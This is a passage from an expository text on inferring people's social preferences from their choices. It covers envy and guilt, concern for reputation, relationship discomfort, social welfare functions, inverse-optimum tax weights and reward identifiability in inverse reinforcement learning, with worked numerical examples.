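Removing altruism from this function worsened the score by about 442 points, and merging envy with guilt worsened it by 233. Charness and Rabin's function came 268th out of 526 and Fehr and Schmidt's came 292nd. Neither has exponents, which improved the fit more than any other feature did, so these ranks are weaker evidence against the two functions than they seem. When two functions were allowed instead of one, 37 of the 73 students were fitted better by the second than by the best overall function. In the second function, the value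 of each payoff depends on whether it is above or below 3, the middle of the range.

The estimate that people weigh their own payoff roughly nine times as heavily as a stranger's, which would make λ about 0.11, is an average of individual ratios for only 30 of the 73 students. The researchers left out students with a negative weight on either payoff, although the percentages they report imply that at least 40 should have remained. An average of ratios is also sensitive to a few people whose altruism is close to zero. Among the same 30 students, self-interest made up on average 75.5 per cent of the two weights combined, or about three to one. The average weights of all 73 students were 0.68 and 0.05, or about fourteen to one. It is safe to conclude that people mostly favour themselves over strangers, but not to build the ratio of nine into a model as a constant.

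The exponents p and q averaged 0.83 and 1.34, so the other player's gains mattered disproportionately more as they grew. A ratio of nine to one for a difference of one point therefore falls to between four and five to one for a difference of four points.

Stanley and colleagues also found that guilt outweighed envy, with averages of 0.26 and 0.02, whereas most earlier research had found the opposite. They checked this with two simpler agents that had no exponents, one with more guilt (g = 0.75, e = 0.25) and one with more envy (the reverse), and tried each with many values of s and v. The guilty agent fitted better where s was high and v was low, as they were for most of the students. But the envious agent makes the same choices as a guilty agent whose s is 0.5 higher and whose v is 0.5 lower, so the check cannot tell these two agents apart, which is the same problem as with the three rows.

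The distinction therefore depends on the exponents, which are hard to estimate. When the researchers simulated players with known parameters, the correlations between true and estimated values were only 0.39 for p and 0.37 for r. Those for envy and guilt were higher, at 0.71 and 0.60, so the curvature carries some information. We can be more confident in a more modest conclusion that ignores the exponents. The average weights alone imply a λ of roughly 0.7 for someone who is ahead and 0.05 for someone who is behind, which is the same pattern as on the slider, whatever we call the motive.

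Before seeing any choices, however, predictors assumed on average that envy would be stronger than guilt, and they underestimated how far self-interest would dominate. Their expectations were unrelated to their own preferences, so they were not simply assuming others were like themselves.

About a third of the students had a negative weight on the other player's payoff, which the researchers took as a sign that malice is fairly common. One might object that average altruism was so close to zero that estimation error alone would give some harmless students a negative weight. The students were also playing for points under time pressure, in return for course credit. They knew they might meet the same players again, which gave them a reason to care about their reputation.

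### Acting for an audience

Caring about how one looks differs from envy and guilt because it depends on what other people will conclude from an action. A model of it needs an observer inside the chooser's head. Kleiman-Weiner, Shaw and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments*, built one in three steps. They began with a chooser who cares about other people's payoffs and about fairness. They then added a judge, who sees the choice and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability that the chooser was playing favourites. Finally, they gave the chooser a reason to care about the judge's answer:

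U = U(without an audience) − k × P(favouritism | action)

The number k is how much the chooser minds looking biased. The model explains why people sometimes waste money to avoid an unequal result. Participants imagined allocating bonuses to two equally good employees. They could give one $1,000 and the other $100, or give both the same amount. When the equal option gave each employee $100, over three quarters of the 89 participants chose it, although the unequal option would have given one employee $900 more and the other no less. When the equal option gave both employees nothing, almost half still chose it.

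A dislike of inequality could also produce these choices. But another 104 people judged that someone who gave the unequal bonuses liked the employee who got more better, even when the only alternative was to give nothing. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which adults and children willingly created inequality at their own expense, but were less willing when it might look like favouritism. Envy would instead make people more reluctant when they themselves got less. A coin flip is a cleaner test, because the result is just as unequal but no longer a sign of favouritism.

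Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg (2025), in *Taking others for granted*, applied the idea to concern for a single person. In a slightly simplified form, their chooser maximises

U = own payoff + λ × other's payoff − δ × gap

The gap is the distance between what the other person would believe about the chooser's λ after the action and what the chooser wants them to believe. The number δ is how much the chooser cares about this gap. If the other person already believes what the chooser wants, the chooser has little to gain by making an effort. If the other person will not change their mind or cannot see the action, the gap is the same whatever the chooser does, so only the first two terms affect the choice.

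The researchers tested this with 99 people, one of whom they excluded. Each participant had to get to a work meeting, and on the way a cartoon villager asked them to deliver something to a friend. Taking the long road made it obvious that they had delivered the item, but they would miss the meeting. The short road got them there on time but made it obvious that they hadn't delivered it. On the middle road they could choose whether to deliver the item, and the villager would never know whether they had.

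Participants delivered the item about 50 per cent of the time when the villager already trusted them, compared with 79 per cent when trust was moderate and 77 per cent when it was low. They delivered it 79 per cent of the time to villagers who changed their minds easily and 63 per cent of the time to villagers who never did. When no villager was there to see, they put the meeting first much more often. A fixed λ predicts none of these differences, because the delivery was worth the same to the villager each time.

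The result for trust could also reflect concern for the villager. The researchers showed trust through the villager's expression, which ranged from very unhappy to very happy, so some participants may have made the delivery to cheer up a sad face. They were also paid a flat fee, so being late for the meeting did not reduce their pay.

These experiments suggest what an observer should look for in Ana's case:

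| Change in the situation | If she cares about Ben | If she wants to look caring |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find out | She still helps | She helps less |
| Ben already thinks well of her | She still helps | She helps less |
| Ben's opinion of her is fixed | She still helps | She helps less |
| She can look helpful without helping | She still helps | She settles for looking helpful |

Helping in private can tell us more about whether someone cares than helping in public, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be caring or image-conscious. A caring person helps with probability 0.9 whether or not anyone is watching, while an image-conscious person helps with probability 0.9 in public and 0.2 in private. The probability that Ana is caring stays at 0.50 if she helps in public but rises to 0.82 if she helps in private.

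Collins, in *Reputation*, describes a 2009 experiment by James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim in which people dividing money changed their offers depending on whether the recipient would infer that the offer came from them.

Even young children seem to understand that people may share because others are watching. In *Young Children Make Use of Reputational Knowledge*, children aged four to seven could ask one of two puppets for stickers. They tended to ask the one who believed that his peers would see a film of what he did. When sharing was against the rules, older children asked the puppet who thought nobody would see. An audience therefore does not always make people more generous, and the observer has to consider what that audience approves of. Btesh and Wu, in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, allow for this by jointly inferring what someone wants for the other person,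 how they want to be seen, and how much they care about being seen that way. In their model, a person may want to seem hostile.

### When custom makes an action awkward

Some actions are weak evidence of either generosity or concern for image. For example, two colleagues might avoid sharing a dessert because it would be awkward, but an observer who knows only about payoffs and effort might conclude that they did not much want it.

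The discomfort term in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* allows for this. The model considers the pair as one planner, who chooses among actions by the softmax rule with the utility

U = value of the outcome − effort − discomfort

discomfort ∝ risk × (1 − I)^k

Risk is how much an action exposes the two people to each other, for example through saliva, touch or private information. I is the intimacy of their relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the most intimate, and k sets how quickly discomfort fades as intimacy grows. Intimacy differs from λ, since colleagues may care a great deal about each other's success and still not want to drink from the same cup.

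Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two people want a burrito that is worth 3 units to them. They can take turns biting it, fetch a knife and cut it, or leave it. Fetching the knife takes 0.5 units of effort if it is near and 2 if it is far. Taking turns biting causes 3.2 units of discomfort for colleagues and 0.4 for a couple. If an observer thinks colleagues and couples are equally likely and sees the pair take turns biting, the probability that they are a couple rises to 0.90 if the knife was near, but only to 0.81 if it was far, because even colleagues might put up with some awkwardness to avoid fetching a distant knife.

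Six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States tested this reasoning. Participants read short stories and gave ratings before and after seeing what a pair did. In two experiments, participants knew the pair's relationship and judged how much the pair wanted some food. In two more, they knew how much the pair wanted the food and judged the relationship. The last two repeated both tasks with other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag, lending an unlocked phone or comparing salaries. In four of the six, participants also had to infer how much effort the less awkward option would have taken.

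People took sharing as stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and refusing to share as stronger evidence of indifference when it was intimate. The model's predictions correlated with people's average changes of opinion at 0.991 for judgments of desire, 0.987 for judgments of relationships and 0.988 for the stories without food. A reduced model without discomfort gave nearly the same estimate of desire for every relationship and could not infer the relationship at all. Another, with discomfort alone, correctly treated risky sharing as a sign of intimacy but did not account for hunger or a distant knife as other possible explanations.

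The model also carried over to new situations. When the researchers fitted its utility weights only to the food stories, its correlation for the other stories was still 0.977.

These correlations are high partly because of averaging over 16 stories and many participants, and partly because the researchers revised the model after looking at its errors, giving more weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question. In the version they had registered in advance, adding discomfort did not clearly improve predictions of individual answers in the two experiments that asked about both desire and effort. It still helped a great deal whenever participants had to judge the relationship, so the evidence for including discomfort is strongest where people infer how close two people are.

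### Using a language model to list the options

In most earlier experiments, the researchers wrote the list of options or used a maze with obvious moves. Everyday life has no such list, and the inference depends heavily on which options the observer considers. If the observer in the burrito example forgets the knife and considers only biting or leaving, the probability that the pair are a couple falls from 0.90 to 0.67.

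In the relationship experiments, the researchers used Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to list the other actions each pair could realistically have chosen. The prompt included what the pair had done and the question the observer was trying to answer. The model usually listed two to four alternatives. The researchers repeated this step 20 times for each version of each story, because the answers varied. In separate requests that left out which action the pair had taken, the model scored every action from 0 to 6 for how fully it achieved the goal, how much effort it took and how much it exposed the two people to each other. When a story stated how close the pair were or how much they wanted something, the model also rated that from 0 to 100. The researchers then used these scores and ratings in the softmax rule and Bayes' rule to infer whatever the story did not state.

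Dividing the task this way lets a planning model work on ordinary written stories. The short lists also keep the calculation small, which makes it more plausible that people do something similar. Because the steps are separate, a researcher who gets a strange answer can check whether the list, the scores or the inference caused it.

The method can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. The language model was given the relationship when it listed the alternatives, so its assumptions about couples and colleagues could enter through the list. This happened to a small extent, and it was the only way the relationship could affect the version of the model without discomfort. The comparison between versions is still fair because they all used the same lists and scores. But the researchers did not check these against lists and scores written by people, so a close match with people's judgments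 does not show that people consider the same alternatives.

The scores also reflect American culture. The researchers told the language model to answer as "a regular adult from the United States", which suited their participants, but they warn that such instructions do not fully correct its bias towards Western norms. In some communities, people in fairly formal relationships eat from a common dish, kiss on meeting or discuss their salaries. An observer who used American scores there would conclude that two new colleagues sharing a plate were close friends.

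## Inferring how a decision-maker weighs several people's welfare

So far Ana has weighed her own welfare against one other person's. Now suppose she is choosing a restaurant for Ben and Carla and won't eat there herself. Her own payoff no longer affects the choice, and the observer has to work out how she combines Ben's welfare with Carla's. A social welfare function is a rule that combines several people's welfare into one ranking of outcomes.

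If Ana goes by the sum, she picks the option with the largest total. If she goes by maximin, she picks the option under which the worse-off person does best. If she cares strictly about equality, she picks the option with the smallest gap, however little each of them gets. Two choices are enough to tell these rules apart. The numbers are Ben's welfare and Carla's:

| Choice | Sum | Maximin | Strict equality |
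|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) or (9, 4) | (9, 4) | (6, 6) | (6, 6) |
| (8, 4) or (3, 3) | (8, 4) | (8, 4) | (3, 3) |

All three rules require Ben's and Carla's welfare to be measured on the same scale. If each of them rates their own welfare out of ten and Ben rates generously, the observer may be wrong about who is worse off.

### From the sum to the worst-off

The sum and maximin are two points on one scale. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, describe a decision-maker by the weighted power mean:

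M = (Σ wᵢ × uᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is the welfare of person i, which must be positive, and wᵢ is the weight on that person. The weights add up to 1. The lower p is, the more the worse-off count. At p = 0 the formula becomes a product, in which each person's welfare is raised to the power of their weight. With equal weights, the outcome (9, 4) has these values:

| p | Rule | Value of (9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
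| 1 | Average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does | 6.5 |
| 0 | Nash welfare, which ranks them by the product | 6.0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 5.5 |
| −3 | No common name | 4.9 |
| −∞ | Maximin | 4.0 |

The value of (6, 6) is 6 whatever p is, and the value of (9, 4) is less than 6 only when p is below 0, so Ana should choose (6, 6) over (9, 4) only if her p is below 0. If she then chooses (9, 4) over (5, 5), her p must be above about −2.6, assuming she makes no mistakes. Each choice sets a threshold for p, as each of her gifts did for λ.

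No value of p can explain choosing (3, 3) over (8, 4). A power mean always lies between the lowest and highest welfare in the group, so (3, 3) is worth exactly 3 and (8, 4) is worth at least 4. An observer who assumes a power mean has to treat that choice as a mistake, even if Ana made it on principle.

### Choosing a drink for two guests

To find out which rule people use, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked them to imagine managing a hotel and serving one drink to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one of them, every drink was the best choice under a different rule:

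| Drink | Enjoyment of the two guests | Total | Worse-off guest | Best under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | Equality |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | Maximin |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | Sum |
| Fourth | 12 and 2 | 14 | 2 | Maximax |

Maximax means making the happiest person as happy as possible. In most of the other tables, one drink was best under several rules, so a single choice revealed little about which rule a person was using. The researchers scored every drink on all four rules, relative to the best drink in its table. They then used the maximum entropy method to find the mix of rules that best explained each person's 20 choices.

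Maximin fitted best for 83 per cent of the 36 people who did the basic version, and the sum fitted best for only 3 per cent. In three other versions, a robot served the drink, and the guests were friends, strangers or not described. Maximin still fitted best for 63 to 83 per cent of participants in those versions.

These figures show which rule came closest to people's choices, but not how strictly people followed it. The researchers required the four weights to add up to 1, which in effect fixed β at a low value. In their model, even someone who cared only about the worse-off guest would choose the second drink in the table 33 per cent of the time. Participants' choices also scored far above chance on the total and on equality, so many people may have cared about more than one thing. Still, the average weights from half the participants and half the tables predicted 73 per cent of the other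 participants' choices on the other tables, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

The result changed when the researchers told participants that they were one of the two guests but not which one. Maximin fitted best for 48 per cent of 33 people, maximax for 27 per cent and the sum for 18 per cent. When the researchers analysed all the answers as if one person had given them, maximin got a weight of 0.52 and the sum 0.48, whereas maximin got all the weight in the other four versions. Their overall test found no reliable difference between the five versions, but it compared total scores, which vary little because every drink scores something on every rule. A gap as large as 30 out of 36 people against 16 out of 33 would rarely arise by chance.

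The change is harder to interpret. Someone with an even chance of being either guest can expect 7.5 units from the third drink and 6.5 from the second, so a person maximizing their own expected payoff and a person maximizing the guests' total would both choose the third. Some participants seemed to be thinking about luck. One wrote that "one of us might as well be very happy", while people choosing for others more often used words like "fair" and "balanced". When choosers have a stake in the outcome, an observer has to separate their attitude to risk from their view of how to treat other people.

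### Serving more than one round

An observer can also go wrong by judging each choice separately. Suppose the manager serves two rounds from the same table. Serving the second drink twice gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving the third drink and then the fourth gives them 16 and 13, so the worse-off guest gets 13 instead of 10, even though each round looks unfair on its own.

Gates and colleagues gave 24 people two rounds per table. When the researchers analysed the totals, maximin fitted best for 87 per cent of participants. When they treated each round as a separate decision, it fitted best for 58 per cent in the first round and 46 per cent in the second. With three rounds, the model predicted 11 per cent of the combinations of drinks people picked, little better than the 5 per cent expected from guessing. Difficulty with the arithmetic was probably part of the reason. When other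 participants chose from six options with the three-round totals already added up, the model predicted 60 per cent of their choices.

These results don't establish that people generally favour maximin, because the experiment had only two guests, used only positive numbers and avoided extreme trade-offs. The researchers expect that practically everyone would choose (4, 80) over (4, 4), for example. People's choices also depend on why the recipients want something. Gates and colleagues discuss a 1984 study by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel, who asked people to divide fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for its vitamins, 82 per cent chose the maximin division, compared with 28 per cent when it was a matter of taste. In the taste version, 35 per cent chose the largest total. So an observer who learned Ana's rule from how she shares out medicine could easily mispredict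 how she shares out cake.

### Kin, friends and strangers

The hotel guests were interchangeable, but Carla may be Ana's sister. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, asked how a child could work out from adults' behaviour how much they value different people, including people the child has never met. They proposed that the child infers weights on kinds of relationship:

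weight on Carla = attachment to Carla + Σ wₖ × fₖ(Ana, Carla)

Here fₖ is 1 if relationship k holds between Ana and Carla and 0 if it doesn't, and wₖ is how much that relationship matters to Ana. The relationships are being kin, belonging to the same group, having a history of mutual help, belonging to a wider community of cooperators, and simply being a person. Another weight represents Ana's concern for herself. The attachment term represents any feelings Ana has about Carla that these relationships don't explain.

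Suppose Ana's weights are 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for friends, 0.1 for her own group and 0.1 for everyone, and that the weights that apply to a person are added together. Her sister, who belongs to her group, gets 0.5, a friend from another group gets 0.3 and a stranger from another group gets 0.1. The observer can then predict a weight of 0.4 for a cousin from another group without having seen Ana and the cousin together.

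The learner also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, and infers the group's average along with each person's weights. The learner therefore assumes that someone they have hardly seen is fairly typical of their group. The learner can see kinship and group membership, but has to work out from behaviour which people have a history of helping each other.

In the simulations, a learner watched a society of 20 artificial agents in two groups. In some decisions, an agent could give up some welfare so that another gained more. In others, an agent chose which of two others to benefit. The learner mostly saw its own relatives and group. Its estimates improved as the number of decisions it saw rose from 500 to 1,000 and then 2,000. It quickly learned the weights of its relatives and its own group but remained unsure about the other group. It also quickly worked out who belonged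 to the community of cooperators, but was slower and less accurate about individual friendships.

As in most simulations of this kind, the learner had the right planning model. It also knew exactly what each decision was worth to everyone, which a child would not. The simulations show that the inference is possible in principle, not that children make it. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) later applied similar ideas to real people's moral judgments, with driverless cars in mind.

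Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also simulated how such weights change. Each new learner moved its weights towards those of the people it valued and adjusted them to fit its own attachments. For example, someone who values only their own group but grows fond of an outsider can remove the inconsistency by putting more weight on everyone. When a quarter of each generation formed an attachment to a randomly chosen agent, concern for people in general outweighed concern for kin and group within three generations. When attachments formed mostly between agents who already met often, this took about ten generations. Without the adjustment to fit attachments, the weights hardly changed. These results suggest that an estimate of someone's weights can go out of date, though they follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about history.

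### How many decisions an observer needs

An observer who considers both favouritism and concern for the worst-off can confuse the two. Suppose Ana chooses to give Ben and Carla 6 each rather than give Ben 9 and Carla 4. She may want to protect whoever is worse off, or she may be maximising a weighted sum of their payoffs, with more than 0.6 of the weight on Carla. The observer can distinguish these motives by changing the unequal option to 4 for Ben and 9 for Carla. Someone protecting the worse-off would still choose 6 each, while someone favouring Carla would choose the unequal option.

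With more people, there are more weights to learn. Pardeshi and colleagues studied how the number of decisions an observer needs to see grows with d, the number of people affected. They assumed that the observer knows everyone's welfare under both options in each decision and wants to predict similar future decisions. If the weights are known, the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to log d, because only p is left to learn. If the weights are unknown, it grows in proportion to d × log d. Going from 10 people to 1,000 therefore triples the number of decisions needed when the weights are known and multiplies it by 300 when they are unknown.

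If the decision-maker picks the wrong option with a fixed probability ρ, the requirement grows by a further factor of 1 / (1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter of the decisions are wrong. The researchers also considered a more realistic version, the softmax rule applied to the logarithm of M, in which mistakes are more likely when two options are nearly equal.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method using earlier researchers' estimates of how 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations at a food charity in the United States valued different ways of allocating donations. They chose a value of p and a set of weights, and used these with the estimates to simulate noisy decisions. The method recovered the weights more accurately with more data and less noise. The test doesn't show how the charity itself balances people's interests, because the researchers simulated the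 decisions.

Estimates of p varied more when the observer saw only choices and the true p was negative. The researchers suspect that changes in p make less difference when p is negative. For example, the value of the outcome (9, 4) falls from 6.5 to 5.5 between p = 1 and p = −1, but only from 4.9 to 4.6 between p = −3 and p = −5. An observer may be able to predict nearly all of someone's decisions without knowing exactly how much priority that person gives to the worst-off.

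### Reading welfare weights off a tax schedule

Economists can infer a government's welfare weights from its tax schedule. Normally they start with a social welfare function and calculate the best taxes. The inverse-optimum method starts with the actual taxes, assumes they are the best available, and calculates the weights that would make them so. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, Saez and Stantcheva (2013) define a tax system as optimal if no small budget-neutral reform could raise the weighted sum of people's gains and losses. Isaak and Jessen (2023) explain in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights* that the cost of giving a group one more euro must therefore equal the weighted benefit.

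That cost usually differs from one euro because people change how much they earn. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, estimated it using all US income tax returns from 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes. Giving a dollar to people with the lowest earnings cost the government about $1.15, because some of them adjusted their earnings to get more tax credit. Giving a dollar to people with the highest incomes cost about $0.65, because lower tax rates led them to earn more, and they paid tax on the extra.

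The government could therefore take $1 from the poor and give the rich $1.77. If it declines, it must value a dollar for the poor at least 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the rich. It could also take $1 from the rich and give the poor about $0.57. If it declines that too, that ratio is at most 1.77. The two refusals fix the ratio at 1.77, just as Ana's gift and her refusal put limits on λ.

These weights apply to dollars, not welfare, so they don't directly reveal a social welfare function. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an extra dollar does ten times as much good for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000, and a government maximizing total welfare would weight those dollars ten to one. A ratio of 1.77 over a similar income gap would mean that the government cares less about a poor person's welfare than a rich person's, that extra money matters more to the rich than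 the logarithm implies, or that the taxes are not optimal.

The answer also depends heavily on how strongly people respond to taxes. In the simplest model used by Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, the average weight on people at or above a given wage, relative to the average for the whole population, is

S = 1 − [t / (1 − t)] × [ε / (1 + ε)] × a

Here t is the tax rate on an extra euro earned at that wage, and ε is the percentage by which people work more when they keep 1 per cent more of each hour's pay. The number a is larger when many people earn about that wage and few earn more. With made-up values of t = 0.6 and a = 3, S is 0.59 if ε is 0.1, so the government values the rich somewhat less than the average person. If ε is 0.5, S is −0.5, so the government apparently prefers the rich to be worse off.

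Bourguignon and Spadaro found this problem in France, where some plausible values of ε gave the richest taxpayers a negative weight. A negative weight means the tax rate is so high that cutting it would bring in more revenue. The more likely explanations seem to be that the government underestimated how strongly people would respond to taxes, that the economists overestimated it, or that high taxes on the rich were popular. The government might instead have wanted to hurt the rich, even at everyone else's expense.

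The main objection to the inverse-optimum method is that it treats the government as a perfect chooser, so every mistake and political bargain affects the weights it infers. A tax schedule is a compromise between parties, built up over decades and shaped by lobbying, elections and mistaken forecasts. When inferring a single person's values, an observer can allow for mistakes with the softmax rule and check whether repeated choices are consistent.

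Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, inferred the weights implied by Swedish taxes between 1971 and 2012. The weights were high for people who did not work and low for people with low earnings, with a hump around the median. A policymaker who weighted people equally and maximized either total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off would not normally value a dollar more for a middle earner than for a poorer worker, but parties competing for voters in the middle might well do so.

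Bastani and Lundberg addressed one source of error by using values of ε that reflect how strongly people were thought to respond to taxes. This is the right approach for inferring intentions, just as Ana's walnut cake is evidence of what she thought Ben would like. But it can't show whether the intention was to help people or to win an election.

Hendren himself uses the weights to measure how much one group must give up for another to gain a dollar through the tax system. By that measure, rising inequality made US economic growth worth 15 to 20 per cent less than in the usual figures. The calculation needs good estimates of how people respond to taxes, but it doesn't depend on why the government chose the tax schedule.

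## When different values explain the same behaviour

Unlimited data would show an observer exactly how often a person takes each action in each situation. Even with the right planning model, the observer usually couldn't work out the person's values from this, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if no other would fit the behaviour equally well. Not knowing what mistakes the person tends to make adds to the ambiguity, but some remains even when the observer knows this perfectly.

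The root of it is that choice probabilities depend only on differences in long-run value. If π(a | s) is the probability that someone takes action a in state s, the softmax rule implies

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

Adding 10 units to the value of every action in a state leaves the person's choices unchanged, so the observer can't learn from them how good that state is overall. The observer also can't tell how much of a difference in Q comes from the action itself and how much from what it leads to. For example, someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*).

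Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much about rewards remains unknown. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves one unknown number per state. They proved that the observer can assign any long-run values to the states, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed behaviour. People who never make a worse choice are even harder to interpret, because a reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with anything they do.

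### Potential shaping

A simple formula connects the reward functions that fit equally well. Choose any number h(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the rewards to

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential shaping in 1999. It changes the reward for each step by adding the potential of the state the person is likely to enter next and subtracting the potential of the state she is leaving. These changes cancel out over a whole route.

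The woman can either buy coffee next to her office or walk to a square, where she chooses between the far café and a third one. As before, β = 1 and she does not discount future rewards. Suppose that going without coffee is worth 0 to her, coffee from the near or third café is worth 2, coffee from the far café is worth 3, and the walk is worth −1. Giving the square a potential of 4, and everywhere else a potential of zero, raises the reward for the walk from −1 to 3 and lowers the rewards for the far and third cafés to −1 and −2. With these new rewards, she loves the walk and dislikes the coffee at the square. But each complete trip has the same total reward as before, so she makes the same choices.

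An even stranger explanation also fits, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability, log π(a | s), divided by β. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the soft Bellman equation gives every state a value of log 1 = 0. Her actions therefore don't affect her future prospects, and she takes each one with the observed probability only because of how much she likes the action itself. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, without further restrictions, no reward function fits the data better than this one. A reward function built this way would fit equally well if she chose her actions at random.

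Here are the three explanations, with the probability that each predicts for walking on to the square:

| | Dislikes the walk | Loves the walk | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: near café | 2 | 2 | −0.86 |
| Reward: walk to the square | −1 | 3 | −0.55 |
| Reward: far café | 3 | −1 | −0.31 |
| Reward: third café | 2 | −2 | −1.31 |
| Walks on, at present | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Walks on, if the walk takes 1 unit more effort | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
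| Walks on, if the third café goes out of business | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Walks on, if builders close the square half the time | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

### Which predictions survive the ambiguity

The last row shows why the ambiguity matters. Suppose she can't tell whether the square is open until she gets there, and goes back to work without a coffee if it is closed. She will now usually stay near the office if she dislikes the walk, but if she loves it she will walk on more often than before, since half the time she gets the walk without the coffee. With the log-probabilities as rewards, every state still has a value of zero whatever the builders do, so the prediction is that she will carry on exactly as before, which is no better than copying her past behaviour.

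The "Loves the walk" prediction differs because the 4 extra units come from the walk itself. If they came from arriving at the square, she wouldn't get them when it was closed, and the prediction would be 0.21 again. Cao and colleagues note that Ng, Harada and Russell added their potentials to rewards that depend on where the agent actually ends up, and that shaping in this form leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. But an observer who has only seen the walk lead to the square can't tell whether she enjoys the walk or the arrival.

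The different rewards also give the same predictions in the other cases. Making the walk harder changes one reward by a known amount, and closing the third café removes an option, but neither changes where any remaining action leads, so the potentials still cancel out. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important kinds of prediction come out the same even when the rewards are not identifiable. This helps an economist forecast the effect of a new charge, though the economist still has to know how much a dollar is worth in units of reward.

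Comparisons between plans are also safe as long as the environment stays the same. In every column, a trip to the far café is worth 1 unit more than a trip to the third café. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that the difference in long-run value between any two policies is the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor don't change. We could therefore use the log-probabilities to tell the woman which café suits her best on today's streets, even though they are an absurd description of what she likes.

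### Assuming some of the answer

For other predictions, the observer needs extra information. Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in each state, and this "anchor action" supplies the missing number for that state. If the observer assumes the coffee at the near and third cafés is worth 2, only the "Dislikes the walk" column fits.

The assumption may be wrong. If the woman actually loves the walk and hates the third café's coffee, the observer's model will still fit all her past choices perfectly, so no amount of data from before the builders arrive could reveal the mistake. When they arrive, the observer will expect her to walk on 21 per cent of the time, but she will do so 66 per cent of the time.

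One of the more believable anchors comes from a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, described by Rawat and Rust, of people reading fiction in instalments. The researchers assumed that readers who stop get nothing further from the story, so they set the reward for stopping to zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they wanted to know what happened next. They then simulated different ways of charging and found that it paid to charge for the most engaging episodes and give the weaker ones away.

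An anchor action also has to be common enough to learn from. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows the observer to instead use a known average reward for each state, which could come from separate records of outcomes. In a simulation with 20 actions, the average squared error in the estimated rewards was 0.21 with 5,000 such records, compared with 0.44 when the same method used an anchor action.

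The observer can also restrict the form of the reward function, for example by assuming that only the quality of the coffee matters and that the near and third cafés serve the same coffee. Then the walk is worth −1, and the far café's coffee is 1 unit better than the others'. The observer still doesn't know how much she values having a coffee at all, because she has always had one. And if she dislikes the third café's music, the estimate for the walk will be wrong.

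The simulated ant that learned to crawl after losing two legs benefited from a restriction of this kind. According to Rawat and Rust, Justin Fu and colleagues proved that their method recovers the true rewards, up to a constant, if rewards depend only on the state and the outcome of every action is certain. The assumption about rewards may be reasonable for a robot whose only aim is to reach another place, but it rarely holds in economics, where people care about what an action costs them as well as where it leads.

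Shehab and colleagues consider people whose rewards change over time, so each state has a separate unknown reward at every moment. They look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the period, extending one fixed reward function for as long as it can explain the behaviour, then starting another. This always finds the smallest number of changes that could explain what the person did, though their tastes may have changed more often.

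### Watching the same person in two environments

An observer needs fewer assumptions if they can see how someone behaves when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues proved that observing a person in two environments is enough to identify their rewards up to a constant, as long as the rewards are the same in both and the environments differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the person discounts the future.

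The café example shows how this works. Let x be the unknown potential of the square, so that x = 0 is the woman who dislikes the walk and x = 4 is the woman who loves it. At present x makes no difference to her choices. If builders close the square half the time, the softmax rule gives

log [P(walks on) / P(near café)] = −1.34 + 0.5 × x

If she then walks on 21 per cent of the time, the left side is −1.34 and x must be 0. The observer can still add the same amount to both options at the office, but this never affects her choice between them.

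More generally, each environment allows its own set of potentials, and the observer keeps only the reward functions that fit the behaviour in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this fails when one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second turn the true rewards into the same wrong ones.

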